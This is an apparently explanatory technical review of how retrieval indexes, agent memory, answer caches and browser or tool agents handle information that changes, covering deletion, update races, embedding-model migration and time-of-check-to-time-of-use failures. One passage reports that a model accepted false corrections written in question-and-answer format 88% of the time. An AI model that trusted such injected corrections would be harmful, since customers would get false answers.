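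Keeping earlier versions of a document helps when a customer asks which policy applied in March, but the system has to work out which version each question needs. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives this task to a language model, which classified questions correctly 92% of the time. If the model misclassifies a question about the current policy, the system can retrieve an old version.

Vector databases, the programs that store and search embeddings, seem to delete records reliably when told to. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records in 270 trials across five databases, and no deleted record appeared among the next 40 results. They waited two seconds before searching Weaviate and Milvus again and five seconds for Pinecone, so the trials do not show whether deleted records could still appear in those three databases during the wait.

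Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that a deleted record still influences the search. Many vector databases link each embedding to its neighbours, and deleting one does not restore the links that would exist if it had never been there. In 53 of 54 comparisons, deleting the top result shifted the average position of the top five results more than deleting a similar record outside the top five. But deleting a top result always changes the top five, because another record takes its place. The shift also persisted after a full rebuild of the index, which should have removed any leftover links. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that deleted text distorts later answers.

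Deleted data may still be on the disk. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found embeddings in the files of three systems that had confirmed deleting them, and someone with access to those files could partly reconstruct the original text. This is a serious privacy problem, but it doesn't make the assistant quote an old policy, because ordinary searches skip deleted entries.

Text derived from several documents is harder to remove. Some systems build a graph of people, products and other entities, and summarize each entity using every document that mentions it. After deleting a document, the system has to regenerate those summaries from the remaining ones. *Lightfoot* (2026) notes that summaries of whole groups of entities cannot be traced to their sources. Five of the frameworks it compares can delete a document, but none has documentation or tests that establish whether the resulting graph matches one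 built without it. In such a system, the shop could delete its old policy page and still have "refunds within 30 days" in a summary of the shop.

### Half old and half new

Deleting the old passages and inserting the new ones takes time, and a customer may ask a question before both steps are done. The search may find nothing about refunds if the program deletes first, or return both the old and new limits if it inserts first.

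In *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, Qiu and Chen (2026) measured both problems in Cognee, an open-source memory service that spreads its data across three databases. Cognee's default update writes the new content before withdrawing the old, while its full rebuild withdraws the old content first. They sent about 20 searches a second for a minute while updating one document several times, and repeated this ten times for each condition. One response included a passage in which Alice lived in Seattle and worked at Company X, followed by one in which she lived in San Francisco and worked at Company Y.

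With default updates spread over the minute, 199 of 12,010 searches (1.7%) returned contradictory versions. With four updates in quick succession, 284 did (2.4%). Full rebuilds produced no contradictions, but 325 and 469 searches, respectively, returned incomplete results or an error. Contradictory results are harder to notice than errors because they look like any other result.

These percentages mainly reflect how often the researchers edited the document. Each update produced about a third of a second of contradictory results, which hardly matters for a policy that changes once a month. A failed update is more serious. When the researchers interrupted updates after the new content was added but before the old content was removed, all 50 of the following searches returned a contradiction. The old and new content stayed mixed until they reran the update, at least 15 seconds later. If nobody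 notices such a failure, the contradictions could continue for months.

Searching twice did not help, because the second search could also fall within the update. Two other methods prevented every contradiction in 24,020 searches. A lock makes an update wait for current searches to finish and makes new searches wait for the update. A version counter lets searches and updates run at the same time, but the service checks the counter after each search and repeats the search if an update has started. Under rapid updates, the slowest 5% of searches took at least 1.5 seconds with the counter and 1.2 seconds with the lock, while updates finished slightly sooner with the counter. After a failed update, both methods block all searches until another update succeeds. The assistant cannot answer during that time, so the service needs to retry failed updates automatically.

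A large rebuild can fail in the same way. If it crashes halfway, half the documents are new and half are old, and the search results don't show it. Pan recommends building a complete new index next to the old one, testing it, and then switching all searches to it at once. The old index stays available in case something goes wrong. This requires storage for two indexes, and Pan says most teams skip it because of the extra work.

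### Why similarity cannot identify the current fact

The indexing program can find the old passages of a policy page because they carry the page's identifier. Agent memory collects separate statements from conversations, often without a comparable identifier, so the system has to work out whether a new statement repeats an old one, replaces it or concerns something else.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* gives the example of a memory that contains "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". A question about the port matches both sentences almost equally well, because their embeddings represent their shared subject but not which sentence came later.

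Similarity also does not reliably show whether a new statement corrects an earlier one or repeats it. The paper compared 98 pairs of statements using cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the directions of two embeddings converge. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original statement, and restatements had 0.800. A contradiction may change only one number, while a restatement often changes most of the words. With 22 contradictions and 32 restatements, the difference of 0.012 is too small to establish that contradictions are generally closer. At every similarity threshold the researchers chose for recognising restatements, at least a third of the statements above it were something else. A system that discarded them as repeats could therefore discard a correction.

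The paper's alternative is a fixed rule. The system reduces a statement to a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service", "runs on port" and "8080". If the memory already holds the same subject and relation with a different value, the system gives the old entry an end date and leaves it out of later searches. On four small tests of changing facts, a model using this memory answered 95–100% of questions correctly, compared with 20–47% for ordinary retrieval. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value at most 3% of the time with the rule and 15–40% of the time with ordinary retrieval.

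These results come from the developer of the memory product, and the test statements follow templates with one clear value each. A statement such as "We moved everything to the new port last night" would be much harder to reduce to three parts. The rule also assumes that a new value replaces the old one. If a service listens on two ports, that assumption is false, and the system could hide a correct fact from later searches.

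### When the right result comes first and the answer is still wrong

*StaleBench* tests this problem on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a politician's office. The dates come from Wikidata, a public database. The benchmark uses 424 facts for tuning and 468 for testing. It adds each version of a fact to memory in order, then tests recall of the current version with a question that names no value, such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?"

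Plain embedding search put a stale version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%. Putting the newer of the two closest results first raised the share of questions with the current version first to 92.5%. But this only reorders the results, so the five that went to the model still contained both an old and a current version in 97.4% of cases.

The table shows how well two language models answered from those five results, with and without the year beside each statement.

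| Memory policy | Current version first | Old and current together | Qwen2.5-14B, no years | GLM-4.6, no years | Qwen2.5-14B, with years | GLM-4.6, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, search by similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Same, with the newer of two results first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Match the name in the question, keep old versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
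| Match the name in the question, overwrite old versions | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without years, the reordering made Qwen's answers worse by 22.9 points, even though it doubled the share of correct first results. Reversing the order of the same five results turned that loss into a gain of 13.9 points, so Qwen's answers evidently depended on where the current version appeared.

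Comparing the two policies in the bottom rows shows the cause. Both match the name in the question against a list of known names and put that person's newest statement first, so they returned the same first result for all 468 questions. They differ only in the other four results, which include old versions under one policy but not under the other, which overwrites old versions when new ones arrive. Qwen's accuracy differed by 65.6 points between the two policies and GLM's by 29.5. A team that measured only whether the first result was current would have rated the policies equal.

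Adding the year to each statement removed the gap for Qwen and reduced it to 1.5 points for GLM. This takes much less work than cleaning up the memory, and it fits the earlier finding that models can use dates when both versions are in the prompt. It works only if the dates are right and the memory service returns them. Mem0, a widely used service, does not return the period for which a fact was valid.

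### Recognising the same fact

To overwrite an old version of a fact, the system must recognise that the new statement is about the same fact. This is easy when each statement repeats the full name. In that case, a policy that matched exact names returned the current version first for 97.2% of questions, close to the 97.9% achieved when the researchers told the system which statements belonged together.

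People usually give a full name once and then shorten it. After "Marcelo Ebrard serves as foreign secretary", a later note may begin "Ebrard now occupies the office of". When *StaleBench* used short forms for all later statements, exact matching fell to 16.9%. A similarity threshold, which the paper describes as the usual method in memory services, fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Matching names by their groups of three letters reached 71.4%, and adding a ready-made list of short forms raised this to 77.6%. Even with perfect recognition of matching facts, the score was 82.7%, because the search also performed worse on short names.

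Applying the letter-matching method to the question as well as the stored statements brought the score to 83.1%, without a list of short forms. But all the questions used full names, which made them easier to match than real questions. A customer might write "is it still 30 days for those?", which contains no name to match.

In a smaller test on 150 of the facts, existing memory systems failed in different ways. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. Putting valid facts first raised Qwen's accuracy on Graphiti's results from 59.3% to 89.3%. An older release of Mem0 compared new statements with stored ones and updated the stored ones. The newer release tested lacks this step, and its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 72.0% for the older release.

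The researchers rebuilt ERASE, a published method that uses a language model to keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts closest to each new statement. With GLM-4.6 making these decisions, 98.0% of the final answers were correct. With the smaller Qwen model, the results for 13.3% of questions contained no version of the fact, because the model had also deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention. For records that a company may need later, marking an old fact as invalid is therefore safer than deleting it, provided the search takes the mark into account.

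### Estimating whether a cached answer has expired

An answer cache can still hold outdated answers after the search index has been updated. Using the same expiry time for every question works poorly, since a sports score may change within minutes and a definition may last for years. FreshCache, which Mansoor and colleagues built for web search, instead estimates the risk that a cached answer is out of date for each type of question.

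It starts from the half-lives described earlier, such as 16 days for pages on company policy and 15 hours for news. For a cached answer of age a and a half-life h, the estimated probability that its sources have changed is

1 − 2^(−1.5a/h)

The factor of 1.5 is used because an answer is assumed to go stale sooner than a single page. FreshCache reuses an answer if the probability that it is outdated is at most 10%. Under this limit, it can reuse an answer about a company policy for about 39 hours, one about news for 90 minutes and one about prices for 18 minutes. If the risk is higher, the system may still reuse the list of web addresses from the earlier search, for which the limit is 20%, and write a new answer from the pages. The limit for reusing the text of a page is 35%, since one outdated page among several does less harm than an outdated answer.

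In a simulation 24 hours after the first copies were made, this rule avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of reused results were stale, meaning they came from pages that had changed. A cache with a fixed expiry time for each type of question avoided 72% of searches, and 14.9% of its reused results were stale. A small neural network that also used the website and the wording of the question as inputs avoided 97% of searches and cut the stale share to 0.1%. Only about a third of the page changes affected an answer, so there were fewer wrong answers than stale results.

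The neural network is unlikely to achieve the same result on another system. It reused far fewer results on two outside sets of questions, and the researchers recommend the simple formula for unfamiliar traffic. Asking websites whether a page had changed was also unreliable. Only 11.3% of servers gave the standard reply for an unchanged page, and each request took 565 milliseconds on average.

A risk estimate is most useful for pages that someone else controls. The formula would let the shop reuse its refund answer for 39 hours, compared with six hours now, even though the shop knows exactly when its own policy changed. The shop should delete the affected answers as soon as the new page is in the index. Deleting them at 09:00 on Monday would be too early, because the assistant would write the same wrong answer from the old passages and store it again. FreshCache already records which pages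 each answer used, which is enough to identify the affected entries.

### Correcting precomputed memory

A system can also store the model's processed form of a text. As a model reads, it computes numbers for each token and uses them, through attention, to process later tokens. If these numbers are saved, the model doesn't have to reread a long contract or medical record for every question. But each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one word near the beginning changes the numbers for every token after it, and the system cannot replace a single passage as it would in a search index.

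In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to test ways of keeping precomputed memory current. One form of this memory saves the numbers exactly as the model computed them, which requires the model to read the text only once. A compressed form takes less space but requires training on thousands of generated conversations about the text.

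Shepard tested updates to the compressed form by starting with one patient's record and adding 13 more, one at a time. Training only on each new record took about a fifteenth as much compute as starting again, but the final memory answered 37.5% of questions correctly, hardly better than the 35.0% of a memory that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the older training material raised this to 51.8% and took about half as much compute as a complete retraining. Using all the older material gave 52.5% and took 6% more compute than a complete retraining, which scored 46.4%. The test could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, so the last three scores are effectively equal. Of the updates that worked, mixing in half of the older material took the least compute, but Shepard didn't test any amount between none and half.

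The alternative is to leave the memory alone and give the model a correction with each question. Shepard tested this on questions that require combining two facts, using only those the model answered correctly from the corrected text and incorrectly from the old text. With one correction beside the old text, the model answered 34% correctly. Adding 511 unrelated updates reduced this to 9%, and first selecting the most relevant updates raised it only to 24%. The model did no better when it reread the old text than when it used the saved form, so the failure comes from how this model handles conflicting statements rather than from the saved memory.

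The wording of the correction made a large difference to whether the model used it. When the correction included the customer's question followed by the new answer, the model used it 92% of the time. It also accepted a false answer in the same format 88% of the time. A shop that wrote its corrections this way would need to predict what customers will ask and strictly control who can add corrections.

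For a short policy page, the shop can avoid these problems by saving the uncompressed form and having the model reread the page after every edit. Each update takes one reading, the same as answering a single question without saved memory. Updating becomes a real obstacle only for large collections in compressed form, where one changed fact can require another round of training.

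## Replacing the embedding model of a live index

After an ordinary edit, a system needs new embeddings only for the passages that changed. When a team replaces the embedding model, every embedding in the index goes out of date at once, even though no document has changed. The team can send incoming questions to the new model by editing one setting, but re-encoding the documents (computing a new embedding for each) can take days. If the setting changes first, the system compares question embeddings from the new model with document embeddings from the old one. In the nine-day failure that Paul and Nandy reported, the documents were re-encoded before the setting changed.

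### Why the two models' embeddings cannot be compared

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a page, and two texts count as similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the models produce these directions:

| Text | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund page | 10° | 80° |
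| Delivery page | 80° | 150° |
| Question about refunds | 15° | 85° |

Each model works well on its own, placing the question 5° from the refund page and 65° from the delivery page. But if the system embeds the question with the new model and searches document embeddings from the old one, the question is at 85°, which is 5° from the delivery page and 75° from the refund page. The search returns the delivery page with a high similarity score.

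In this example, the new model's arrows are the old ones turned by 70°. Training rewards a model for placing related texts close together. Turning every arrow by the same angle leaves the angles between them unchanged, so nothing in training makes two separately trained models end up with the same orientation. Real models also differ in which texts they treat as similar, which is why one can be better than another.

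Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between versions of the same model family in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* They encoded the same questions with version 1 and version 1.5, then used each set to search documents encoded with version 1.5. For BGE, a family of open embedding models, the two sets of top-ten results shared 48–64% of their documents. For the GTE family, whose architecture changed between versions, the two sets shared no documents.

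A database can reject an embedding of the wrong length, but that check often misses a change of model. For example, Google's *Embeddings* page lists a default length of 3,072 numbers for both gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2. Settings can also cause a mismatch. For gemini-embedding-2, Google tells developers to put a short description of the task before each text and to use the same task for questions and documents.

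### How long re-encoding takes

Li and colleagues report that encoding 138 million passages took more than 10 hours on eight H200 processors, which are among the faster chips for this work. They estimate that OpenAI's embedding service would charge $166 for the same job with its small model or $1,079 with its large one. Those prices imply about 60 tokens per passage, so a collection of long documents would cost much more. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) projects that encoding on one A100 processor would take half an hour to an hour for a million items and three to six weeks for a billion, not counting the time to build the index.

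The team also needs the original text, because computing new embeddings from the old ones loses accuracy. If the system stored only embeddings, the team has to go back to the source documents.

### Building a second index and switching

The safest method is the one Pan recommends for any large rebuild, a complete second index and a single switch. Qdrant, which makes a vector database, documents the procedure for its own product:

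1. Create an empty collection for the new model's embeddings.
2. Write every new or edited document to both collections, using the matching model for each.
3. Run a background job that reads the old collection, embeds each document with the new model and inserts it into the new collection, but only if it is not already there.
4. When the job has finished, switch searches to the new collection and stop writing to the old one.

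The condition in step 3 matters when someone edits a document during the migration. Suppose the job reads the shop's refund page, which gives customers 30 days. The shop then changes the page to 14 days, and the new version goes into both collections. Without the condition, the job would overwrite the 14-day version with the 30-day version it had already read.

Deletions need separate handling. If the shop deletes a page after the job has read it but before the job has inserted it, the new collection has nothing to delete yet, and the job then adds the page. The withdrawn page would reappear in customers' answers after the switch. Qdrant advises pausing deletions during the migration or writing extra code to handle them.

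Qdrant also allows some collections to hold two embeddings for each document, one from each model. Deleting a document then removes both, and the team can return to the old model by changing which embedding the search uses. Zilliz's *Migrate to a New Embedding Model* describes a similar method for its own database, with a test of the new embeddings before the switch. Either way, the system needs extra storage and has to embed every edit twice. Search gets no worse during the migration because customers still get the old model's results, but they don't benefit from the new model until the switch.

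### Translating new questions into the old space

An adapter is a small function that converts the new model's embedding of a question into one the old index can use. In the two-dimensional example, it would rotate the embedding back by 70°, from 85° to 15°, and the search would find the refund page.

To fit an adapter, a team takes a sample of documents, embeds them with the new model and pairs each result with the document's old embedding. It then chooses the function g that minimises the average of

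‖g(new embedding) − old embedding‖²

which is the squared distance between the converted embedding and the old one. Vejendla used 20,000 pairs and compared a rotation, a more flexible linear map and a small neural network. The neural network took about a minute to fit, and none of the three added more than 10 microseconds to a search.

Vejendla reports that on text, these adapters recovered 95–99% of the recall of full re-embedding, where recall is the share of the correct documents that appear in the top ten results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that the adapter should be compared with the old model instead, because a team that does nothing keeps the old model's results. An adapter is therefore worth deploying only if it beats the old model.

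The main example is an upgrade from MiniLM, a small embedding model, to the medium-sized version of BGE. The old model's recall is 0.8335 and the new one's is 0.8805, so the old model already has 94.7% of the new model's recall. An adapter has to exceed that to improve on the old model. A rotation reached 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%. The table shows this pair and four others.

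| Upgrade | Old model's share of the new model's recall | Best adapter's share | Adapter's recall minus the old model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to BGE base | 94.7% | 64% | −0.272 |
| BGE small to BGE base | 98.3% | 78% | −0.180 |
| BGE base to Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 86% | −0.101 |
| CodeSage small to CodeSage base | 99.9% | 99% | −0.012 |
| Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 8B | 95.4% | 96% | +0.004 |

Zhao and colleagues compared adapters for 15 pairs of embedding models, and only the Qwen3 pair had an adapter that beat the old model. The gain was about a ninth of what full re-encoding would have achieved, and it was below 0.005, the smallest difference the researchers had decided in advance to count.

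### Can both results be right?

Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. Vejendla's text upgrade went from MiniLM to MPNet, two models from the same software library, whereas the main example of Zhao and colleagues moves between model families. Their adapters reached 96% and 99% on the Qwen3 and CodeSage pairs, each from a single family, which is within Vejendla's range. But the best adapter reached only 78% on the BGE pair, which is also from one family.

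The test questions also differed. Vejendla used held-out documents as questions, so the questions resembled the documents used to fit the adapter. Zhao and colleagues used search questions, which are usually much shorter than the passages they should match. This probably made their test harder, but they also tried fitting adapters on questions, and the 64% is their best result from any training set.

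The most important difference is what counted as a correct result. Zhao and colleagues used passages that people had judged relevant. Vejendla used the ten documents that the new model ranked highest, which gives the new model a perfect score by definition. Vejendla does not report how the old model scores on this measure when it embeds the questions itself, so readers cannot tell whether the adapters beat it.

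There is also reason to doubt that an adapter could beat the old model by much, because the fitting procedure tries to reproduce the old model's embeddings. An adapter that did so perfectly would return exactly the old model's results. If an adapter finds 99% of the new model's top ten, the old and new models probably already agreed on nearly all of them, and the upgrade would change little. For MiniLM and BGE, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that 21.5% of the new model's top ten were missing even from the old model's top 50.

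Vejendla's baseline without an adapter is hard to explain, because new questions still found 59–72% of the expected documents in the old text indexes. The figure was 21% even when the old embeddings were averaged GloVe word vectors, a much older method. If the old and new embeddings were unrelated, a search of a million items should return almost none of the expected top ten, as Li and colleagues found for GTE. So the choice of models and the set-up explain some of the disagreement, but the 95–99% result needs an independent repeat of the MiniLM-to-MPNet test, with human judgements and the old model as a baseline.

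Adapters can still be useful. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear map between embedding versions reached parity in live-traffic tests at LinkedIn, where moving to a new version takes months or quarters. The embeddings feed recommendation models that the company retrains separately, so the map gives each team time to move. An adapter also makes sense if a provider withdraws the old model and the team can no longer embed questions with it. The team can still fit the adapter using the document embeddings in the old index.

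### Letting the old index nominate candidates

In window re-ranking, the old index supplies a shortlist and the new model ranks it. The system embeds the question with the old model and fetches the closest K documents, called the window. It computes a new embedding for each document in the window that lacks one and stores it for later. Then it embeds the question with the new model and ranks the window by similarity. A background job re-encodes the remaining documents.

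In the upgrade from MiniLM to BGE, a window of 50 documents brought recall to within 0.0023 of the new model's. By the time the system had answered the test questions, it had re-encoded 26.4% of the million passages. A system building a second index instead had encoded only 3% by then and was still returning the old model's results.

The new model cannot rank a document that the old index leaves out of the window. These omissions hardly affected recall in this test, but the test may have missed some of the loss because people had judged only about one passage per question relevant. Customers also wait longer. Encoding 50 documents took 31–187 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics card, depending on the model, and a question that arrived during a background batch could wait up to 665 milliseconds more. A window of 25 roughly halved the encoding time and reduced the re-encoded share to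 14.9%, but recall fell to 0.0102 below the new model's.

### Re-encoding gradually

A team might instead replace the embeddings in the existing index a few at a time, but until the last one is replaced, the index holds embeddings from two models. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested the halfway point of an upgrade from version 1.0 to 1.5 of the large BGE model, using questions about 48 invented histories. With the old index, 42.6% of answers were correct. Full re-encoding raised this to 54.5%, but the half-replaced index reached only 47.5%, less than half of that gain. The database raised no error because both versions produce embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

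The mixed index still beat the old one, perhaps because the two BGE versions are so similar that many cross-version matches work. With versions as different as GTE's, a mixed index could easily have done worse than the old one. Goyal and Ray therefore advise keeping the versions apart and searching each with its own model. Combining the results requires care, because a similarity of 0.8 from one model does not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Window re-ranking avoids this problem by scoring every candidate with the new model.

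Neo4j's *Migrate to a new embedding model* describes a simpler method for its graph database, which is to pause traffic while replacing the embeddings. If the new embeddings have the same length as the old ones, the team can keep the index but must still replace every embedding in it.

### Predicting how much a window will re-encode

A team can estimate the cost of window re-ranking before it encodes anything. Each question brings K of the N documents into its window. If every document were equally likely to appear, a given document would miss one window with probability 1 − K/N and miss all of the first m windows with probability (1 − K/N)^m. The expected share re-encoded after m questions would then be

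1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With N = 1,000,000 documents, K = 50 and m = 6,980 questions, this is 1 − 0.99995^6980, or 29.5%. The windows have 349,000 places in total, equal to 34.9% of the number of documents, but some documents would appear more than once even if documents were chosen at random.

Zhao and colleagues measured 25.4–26.5%, depending on which model had built the old index. The formula overestimates because documents are not equally likely to appear. Some appear in the windows of many questions, a tendency known as hubness, and the system encodes each of them only once.

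The researchers prove that uneven windows can only lower the expected share, so the formula is an upper bound. For example, with two documents, a window of one and two questions, the expected share encoded is 1 − 0.5², or 75%, if each document has a 50% chance of being chosen each time. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the documents are missed both times with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41, so the expected share is 59%. The proof assumes that questions arrive independently from a fixed mix, and the bound doesn't include documents that the background job encodes.

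The team can get a closer estimate by running a sample of past questions through the old index and counting the distinct documents returned. This took under three minutes for a million passages and needed no new embeddings. On the full collection of 8.8 million passages, the same 6,980 questions gave a bound of 3.9% and a measured share of just under 3.8%. The number of documents re-encoded was only about a quarter higher than for the million passages, because it depends mostly on the number of questions.

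### Why reuse defers the work

The system still has to do the remaining 74% of the encoding in the million-passage test, or 96% in the larger one. The team cannot retire the old index until every document has a new embedding. If it encodes only the documents that customers' questions bring up, it may never finish, since some documents may never appear in a window. It would then have to keep the old index and model running indefinitely. With an adapter, the team re-encodes only the sample used to fit it, and Vejendla lists the need for eventual re-encoding among the adapter's limitations.

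The reduction in computing that Vejendla claims for an adapter, more than 100-fold, is therefore only a postponement. The claim also relies on an estimate that re-encoding a million texts takes about 100 processor-hours, but the same paper also gives an estimate of half an hour to an hour. Some methods speed up a different step, building the new index, by reusing the old index's links between neighbouring documents. One of these, *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026), assumes that the new embeddings already exist.

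Window re-ranking gives better results sooner, which can justify the extra machinery when a rebuild would take weeks and the new model is clearly better. A team should first check that improvement on its own documents. When Zhao and colleagues moved from a million passages to 8.8 million, the advantage of BGE base over BGE small shrank from 0.0154 to 0.0099. One of their planned upgrades, from BGE base to the E5 model, slightly lowered recall.

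The shop has much less to gain from reuse. If its index holds 2,000 passages, windows of 50 could cover up to 99% of them within 200 questions, leaving almost no re-encoding to defer. At Vejendla's projected speed, re-encoding the whole index would take less than ten seconds of computing. The shop should therefore build a second index, test it and switch to it.

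## Agents that act on information that has since changed

The shop changed the rule after the assistant had read it and before the money for the coffee machine went out, so an up-to-date index would not have prevented the refund. This check-to-use gap was long because the refund waited for a person. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, has a gap of several seconds before almost every action.

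Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In the classic case, from operating systems, a program checks that a user has permission to open a file and then opens the file by name. If the name comes to refer to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard remedies. The program can connect to the file once and use that connection for both steps, or the operating system can combine the check and the opening into one atomic operation, which nothing can interrupt.

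### Why a few seconds matter

A browser agent works in a loop in which it takes a screenshot or reads the page's structure, the model decides what to do next, and software carries out the click or keystroke. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) treats a desktop agent's reasoning over a screenshot as the check and the mouse click as the use. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones.

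The risk depends on how quickly the information changes. By the same formula as for stale copies, a refund policy that changes every 30 days on average has about a 1 in 260,000 chance of changing during a ten-second gap, while a price that changes once a minute on average has a 15% chance. Web pages are especially likely to change just after they load, when advertisements and cookie notices appear, which is often when an agent first looks at them.

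Not every change causes an error. Jiang and colleagues state the condition for a failure as

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u is the state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. A ticking clock changes the page but not the effect of clicking "Buy". If an advertisement pushes the "Buy" button down the page, a click at the old position lands on the advertisement.

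The condition fits expiry less neatly, because an expired login code is still the same text, entered in the same box. Su and colleagues use a broader definition that covers expiry. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen where it takes effect.

### How ten browser agents failed

Jiang and colleagues built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five cases on real sites. They tested ten open-source agents. Seven failed all 14 cases, and the other three failed nine.

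| Type of change | Cases | Example | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 constructed, 2 real | The rotating banner on a shopping site moves on before the agent clicks | 7 of 10 |
| Data | 4 constructed, 3 real | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit decides to buy | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | 2 constructed | A login code runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

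The three agents that handled layout changes choose their targets by element rather than by screen position. A click on "the link named Continue reading" reaches that link wherever it has moved, and if the link is gone, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. The way an agent clicks matters more here than the way it reads the page. Midscene, another agent, also reads the page's structure, but it clicks by position and failed every layout case.

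Clicking by element does not help when the ticket price rises, because the button is in the same place and still works, but the price that justified clicking it has changed. If a login code expires before the agent enters it, finding the right box does not help either. The agent may then request a new code, take just as long to enter it, and never log in.

These results do not show how often agents fail in normal use, because the researchers designed the constructed pages to change while the agent was planning. Two of the real cases also use a strict test, in which an agent fails if the share price or Bitcoin price it reports has changed since it looked. Both prices change every few seconds, so a person reading them aloud would sometimes fail too. The ticket case is more serious because the agent exceeded a limit the customer had set.

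### Checking immediately before acting

Jiang and colleagues added a check just before each action, using browsers' built-in functions for reporting changes to a page. When the agent observes the page, the software starts recording which elements appear, disappear or change size, and which text or links change. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. Once the model has chosen an action, the action goes ahead if the record is empty. Otherwise the software cancels it and tells the user that the page has changed.

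The researchers tested the check on a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted the case as failed if any run went wrong. With the check, no case failed. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model still planned from an old view of the page. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle.

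A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click, compared with ten seconds of planning, because a browser cannot freeze a page for an outside program. The researchers tried to make the page change during this gap and succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with one timing method and 3 of 1,000 with another. Closing the gap completely would require a browser function that performs an action only if a stated condition still holds. Jiang and colleagues propose one, but browsers do not yet offer it.

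The experiment does not measure how often the check stops a harmless action, and an agent that never acted would also have had no failures. Any recorded change cancels the click, even a refreshed advertisement at the bottom of the page, and the researchers acknowledge that busy sites can cause unnecessary pauses. The check could also miss a code that expires on the server without visibly changing the page.

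Su and colleagues use a more selective method called NightWatch. A small model monitors the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the agent's target is still visible. Simple rules use its answers to interrupt the main model's planning, cancel an action or let the agent look again once the page has stopped changing. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of about two tasks. On 100 OSWorld tasks, success stayed about the same, but the time spent outside the main model's reasoning fell by a third, partly because the agent no longer waited for a fixed period after each action. Because the questions are the same for every task, they cannot cover task-specific conditions, such as whether a ticket still costs less than a particular customer's limit.

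### Gaps between tool calls

Agents that use tools instead of a screen also leave a gap between one tool call and the next. An agent may find a free calendar slot with one call, and someone else may take it before the agent books it with another. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this with TOCTOU-Bench, which contains 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They marked a task as potentially vulnerable if, in its correct sequence of calls, a later call relied on something an earlier one had read. They marked 56 tasks this way. A change at the wrong moment could cause an error in any of these tasks, but the count does not measure how often such changes happen.

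To find these sequences automatically, the model GPT-4o judged every ordered pair of tools by their descriptions, and a monitor then watched for the pairs GPT-4o had marked as risky. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. These rates are probably low in large part because a tool's description does not show whether two calls in a particular task concern the same calendar entry.

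When the monitor finds a risky pair of tool calls, the system can replace the pair with a fused tool that makes both calls without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

The benefit may be smaller than those times suggest. In one example, the agent had to find the channel where Alice had asked about a coffee mug and reply there. It had already listed the channels, read the messages and written its reply when the system replaced the send command with a tool that lists the channels again and sends the message. The new list helps only if the tool compares it with the one the model relied on, and Lilienthal and Hong describe no such comparison. Fusing is more useful when ordinary code can make the decision, as in "book this slot if it is still free".

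Lilienthal and Hong also had a model rewrite users' requests to discourage plans that check first and act later. By their manual count, this reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 of the 66 tasks (83% to 80%). They report that their three methods together reduced the share of executed runs with vulnerabilities from 12% to 8%. The 12% and 8% figures are far too low to come from the same count.

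The 12% and 8% figures probably count only the runs that the monitor flagged. The monitor detected 14% of vulnerable plans, or about eight of 55, and eight is 12% of 66. A detector with that detection rate and no false alarms would also get the monitor's combined accuracy score of 0.57. On this reading, the fall from 12% to 8% means that the monitor flagged about five runs instead of eight. That is weak evidence of greater safety, because the monitor missed about six in seven vulnerable plans and may have recognised fewer of the rewritten ones.

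### Letting the database make the check

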